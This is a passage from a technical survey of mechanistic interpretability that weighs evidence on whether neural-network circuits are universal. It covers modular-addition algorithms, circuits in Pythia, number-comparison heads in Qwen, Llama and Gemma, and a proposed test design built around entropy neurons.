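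Wu and colleagues' account also explains some of the variation that had looked arbitrary. Two of the representations use matrices of the same size, but networks learned one much more often. They showed that a complete circuit for the more common one needs at least 25 neurons, compared with 100 for the other.

### One template for several algorithms

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock, Pizza and the solutions found by simpler networks all follow one template. This template resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 14 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, it must be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. Of these, only 8 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5.

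In the proposed template, the neurons of each frequency narrow down the answer in a similar way, and the correct answer has the highest total when their scores are added. The sets are usually only approximate. A prime number such as 59 can't be divided exactly into smaller equal sets, so each group of neurons favours numbers that are close together on a rearranged circle. McCracken and colleagues tested MLPs and transformers with one to four layers and found that the inputs to first-layer neurons closely followed simple waves. In most of these networks, they could replace the neurons with fitted waves without lowering accuracy, although the later layers of transformers required more complicated waves.

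The template predicts more than correct answers. McCracken and colleagues proved that $m$ randomly chosen frequencies are enough, with probability at least $\rho$, to put the correct answer's score more than $\delta m$ above every other score, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

where $n$ is the number of possible answers and $m$ is also the highest possible score. For a 95% chance of a lead worth 10% of that maximum, 59 possible answers require 6 frequencies, and 5,900 require only 9. The number of frequencies that the trained networks learned did grow roughly with the logarithm of $n$. The template therefore avoids the objection that it only restates the behaviour.

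The template leaves out how the network computes each score. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures, and accept that Clock and Pizza can be different implementations. The template does not predict that a Pizza network will give a weaker score to 10 + 3 than to 6 + 7. Zhong and colleagues define "Pizza" by the pattern of its scores, not by a particular circuit, so even that label leaves details open. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling of the angle by checking the MLP's outputs, without explaining how its neurons double the angle.

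The template also doesn't explain why one-layer MLPs without trainable input vectors learn about $n/2$ frequencies, far more than the logarithm of $n$. McCracken and colleagues don't know why either, and they ask whether these networks learn something that they and earlier researchers have missed. They also propose that the template extends to all groups, but their argument relies partly on the coset account of reorderings, which Wu and colleagues found incomplete.

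Some of the same researchers later made a stronger claim. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped neurons by frequency and studied each group as a whole, across hundreds of circuits. They concluded that the architectures associated with Clock and Pizza implement the same algorithm with geometrically equivalent representations. If so, the earlier focus on single neurons exaggerated the difference between Clock and Pizza. But a full account of a common algorithm also has to explain why one of Zhong and colleagues' networks gave scores that depended on the distance between the inputs and the other did not.

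### Circuits across training and scale

Language models are much harder to compare, because researchers rarely know all the algorithms that could produce a behaviour. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed circuits for several simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The models learned the tasks, and developed the types of attention head that support them, after similar amounts of training text. During training, one head sometimes lost a function and another took it over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same.

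This is probably the most direct evidence that a language model can keep a mechanism while replacing its parts. But the Pythia models share their training data and most of their design, so the study provides little evidence about models from different companies.

Trott found a similar regularity for an especially simple component, an attention head that mostly attends to the previous token. These heads appeared at similar points in training across nine seeds for each of four Pythia sizes, and somewhat earlier in the larger models. Trott measured only where the heads attend, and notes that establishing their function would require an intervention.

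### Comparing numbers in three model families

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a paper from a student research workshop, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) compared circuits across model families. They gave six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", which all six answered correctly at least 98% of the time. They then swapped the two numbers, which reverses the answer, and copied the output of one attention head at a time from the "Yes" run into the "No" run.

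The table shows how much of the difference between the two runs each head restored, where 1 means all of it. The last column gives the same measure for the strongest connection found between two heads.

| Model | Strongest head | Second | Third | Strongest connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
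| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 | Not tested |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | Not tested |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models share a circuit in which one or two attention heads write a signal for "greater than", which later neurons turn into "Yes" or "No". In Qwen2.5-3B, the neurons that most directly promoted these answers were neuron 9475 in layer 30 and neuron 8338 in layer 31. In Qwen3-1.7B, they were neuron 310 in layer 22 and neuron 806 in layer 21. In Llama and Gemma, the signal seemed to appear earlier and to be spread over more components, so the researchers conclude that the circuit is not universal.

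The results support a weaker conclusion. Gemma looks more distributed than the others, but Llama doesn't. Llama's strongest head restored about 2.6 times as much as its second strongest, a larger gap than in any of the Qwen models. Among the four Qwen models, the connections between heads were clear in the two smaller ones but weak in the two larger ones, so it isn't certain that all four share the same traced circuit.

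The claim that the signal appears earlier in Llama and Gemma is based on whether "Yes" and "No" prompts form separate groups when plotted along the two directions in which the residual stream varies most. In Qwen, the groups separated only after the layer with the strongest heads. But a signal can be present before it is one of the two largest sources of variation, so Qwen's signal may also start earlier than the plots suggest.

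Llama also tokenizes numbers differently. It groups up to three digits into a token, so 1923 becomes "192" and "3", while Qwen and Gemma use one token per digit. Llama may therefore need different first steps to carry out the same comparison, but tokenization can't explain why Gemma differs from Qwen.

Bhardia and colleagues did not trace connections in Llama or Gemma because they found no small set of heads to start from. They acknowledge that a distributed circuit might exist there. Their method found localised components in Qwen but did not find the same arrangement elsewhere. The experiments do not identify which algorithm any of the models uses. For example, they do not distinguish comparing the numbers digit by digit from subtracting one from the other.

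### Separating content from location

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) argues that "are circuits universal?" combines several questions with different answers. The study compares two coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs.

For each construct, such as a `for` loop, Wilam wrote many prompts containing it and found the units that were active on all of them. He then removed the units that were also active when the word "for" appeared outside its usual role, for example in a comment. The concept fraction is the share of units that remain. If 1,000 units responded to the construct and 300 remained, it would be 0.3. Wilam used it to measure how much of a model's activity is dedicated to the construct and not just to the word.

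Constructs with high concept fractions in one model tended to have high fractions in the other, with rank correlations of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. But the fractions peaked at different depths, around layers 17 to 19 of Qwen's 28 layers and around layers 6 and 7 of DeepSeek's 32. The number of active units also grew differently from layer to layer. Wilam concludes that models represent the same things but process them in different places and in different ways.

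The distinction is useful, but the evidence for each part is indirect. The units are coordinates of the MLP block's output, not neurons in the sense used in this report. Wilam uses the same threshold for both models, counting a unit as active if its absolute value exceeds 0.5. If DeepSeek's early outputs are smaller, fewer of its units will pass this threshold, even if the outputs carry the same information. For six Python keywords, hardly any DeepSeek units passed it before layers 10 to 12, so for those keywords at least, the early peak would rest on very few units. Part of the difference in "where" and "how" could therefore come from the scale of the outputs.

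The two models may also agree on which constructs get dedicated units partly because they saw the same prompts, and some keywords are more ambiguous than others. They could agree on this and still process the constructs in different ways. Wilam tested the effect of removing units only for Python in Qwen. Four constructs clearly passed, two were marginal, and one failed.

Wilam predicts that if a third model's fractions peak early, its active units should also increase smoothly and it should share more units between Python and Rust, as DeepSeek does. This prediction could fail, but nobody has tested it yet.

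### A fair test across models

A fair test of whether two models share an algorithm has to allow for different neurons but be strict enough that some pairs of models would fail. Entropy neurons, which regulate a model's confidence, are a good candidate for such a test. Stolfo and colleagues partly traced their mechanism in GPT-2 Small, and we could test whether it also exists in a model from a family they didn't study.

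Before looking at the new model, the researchers should write down the proposed algorithm and at least one rival. Here, the proposal is that attention heads that continue repeated text help activate the neuron, which then lowers the model's confidence that the repetition will continue. A rival is that the neuron responds to any predictable text. The researchers can test these explanations by comparing how the neuron responds to the second copy of a list of random words and to the names of the months in order. Both are easy to predict, but only the random words require the model to copy earlier text.

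The researchers would then choose a neuron in the new model by its role. Its number and its activations on ordinary text don't matter. They could choose the last-layer neuron that writes most strongly in directions with little influence on the logits, using only the model's weights. The proposal then makes three predictions:

- The neuron is more active when the random words appear for the second time, but not on the months.
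- Disabling the heads that continue repeated text reduces this activation.
- Limiting the neuron to its earlier activation makes the model more confident in the repeated words, but has little effect if the researchers hold the final rescaling factor fixed.

Choosing the neuron before the test matters because a flexible enough search can make almost any hypothesis succeed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied interchange interventions that use functions to translate between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if these functions can be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment, even language models with random weights perfectly matched an algorithm for the Mary and John sentences. If a test requires a trained translation, the translation should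 be simple, and researchers should evaluate it on inputs not used in training.

The test also needs a control model that should fail it. Wu and colleagues repeated the coset study's interventions on a network that could not fit the coset account, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. If an intervention gives the expected result even in a network that doesn't fit the account, the same result in another network is weak evidence for the account. For the entropy neuron, researchers could run the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the model and on other last-layer neurons that write equally large vectors.

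A successful prediction in a new model family would be much stronger evidence than finding effective neurons by searching each model separately, as Yavuz did in three families. Several models from one family are also weaker evidence than the same number from different families, because they may share training data and design choices.

A failed prediction is harder to interpret because the new model might use a different algorithm, or it might spread the same role over several neurons or have backups that hide the effect of the edit. To show that the algorithms differ, researchers need a rival algorithm that correctly predicts what the new model does. Zhong and colleagues had this kind of evidence. One network did not fit the Clock algorithm, but it closely matched the scores predicted by the Pizza algorithm.
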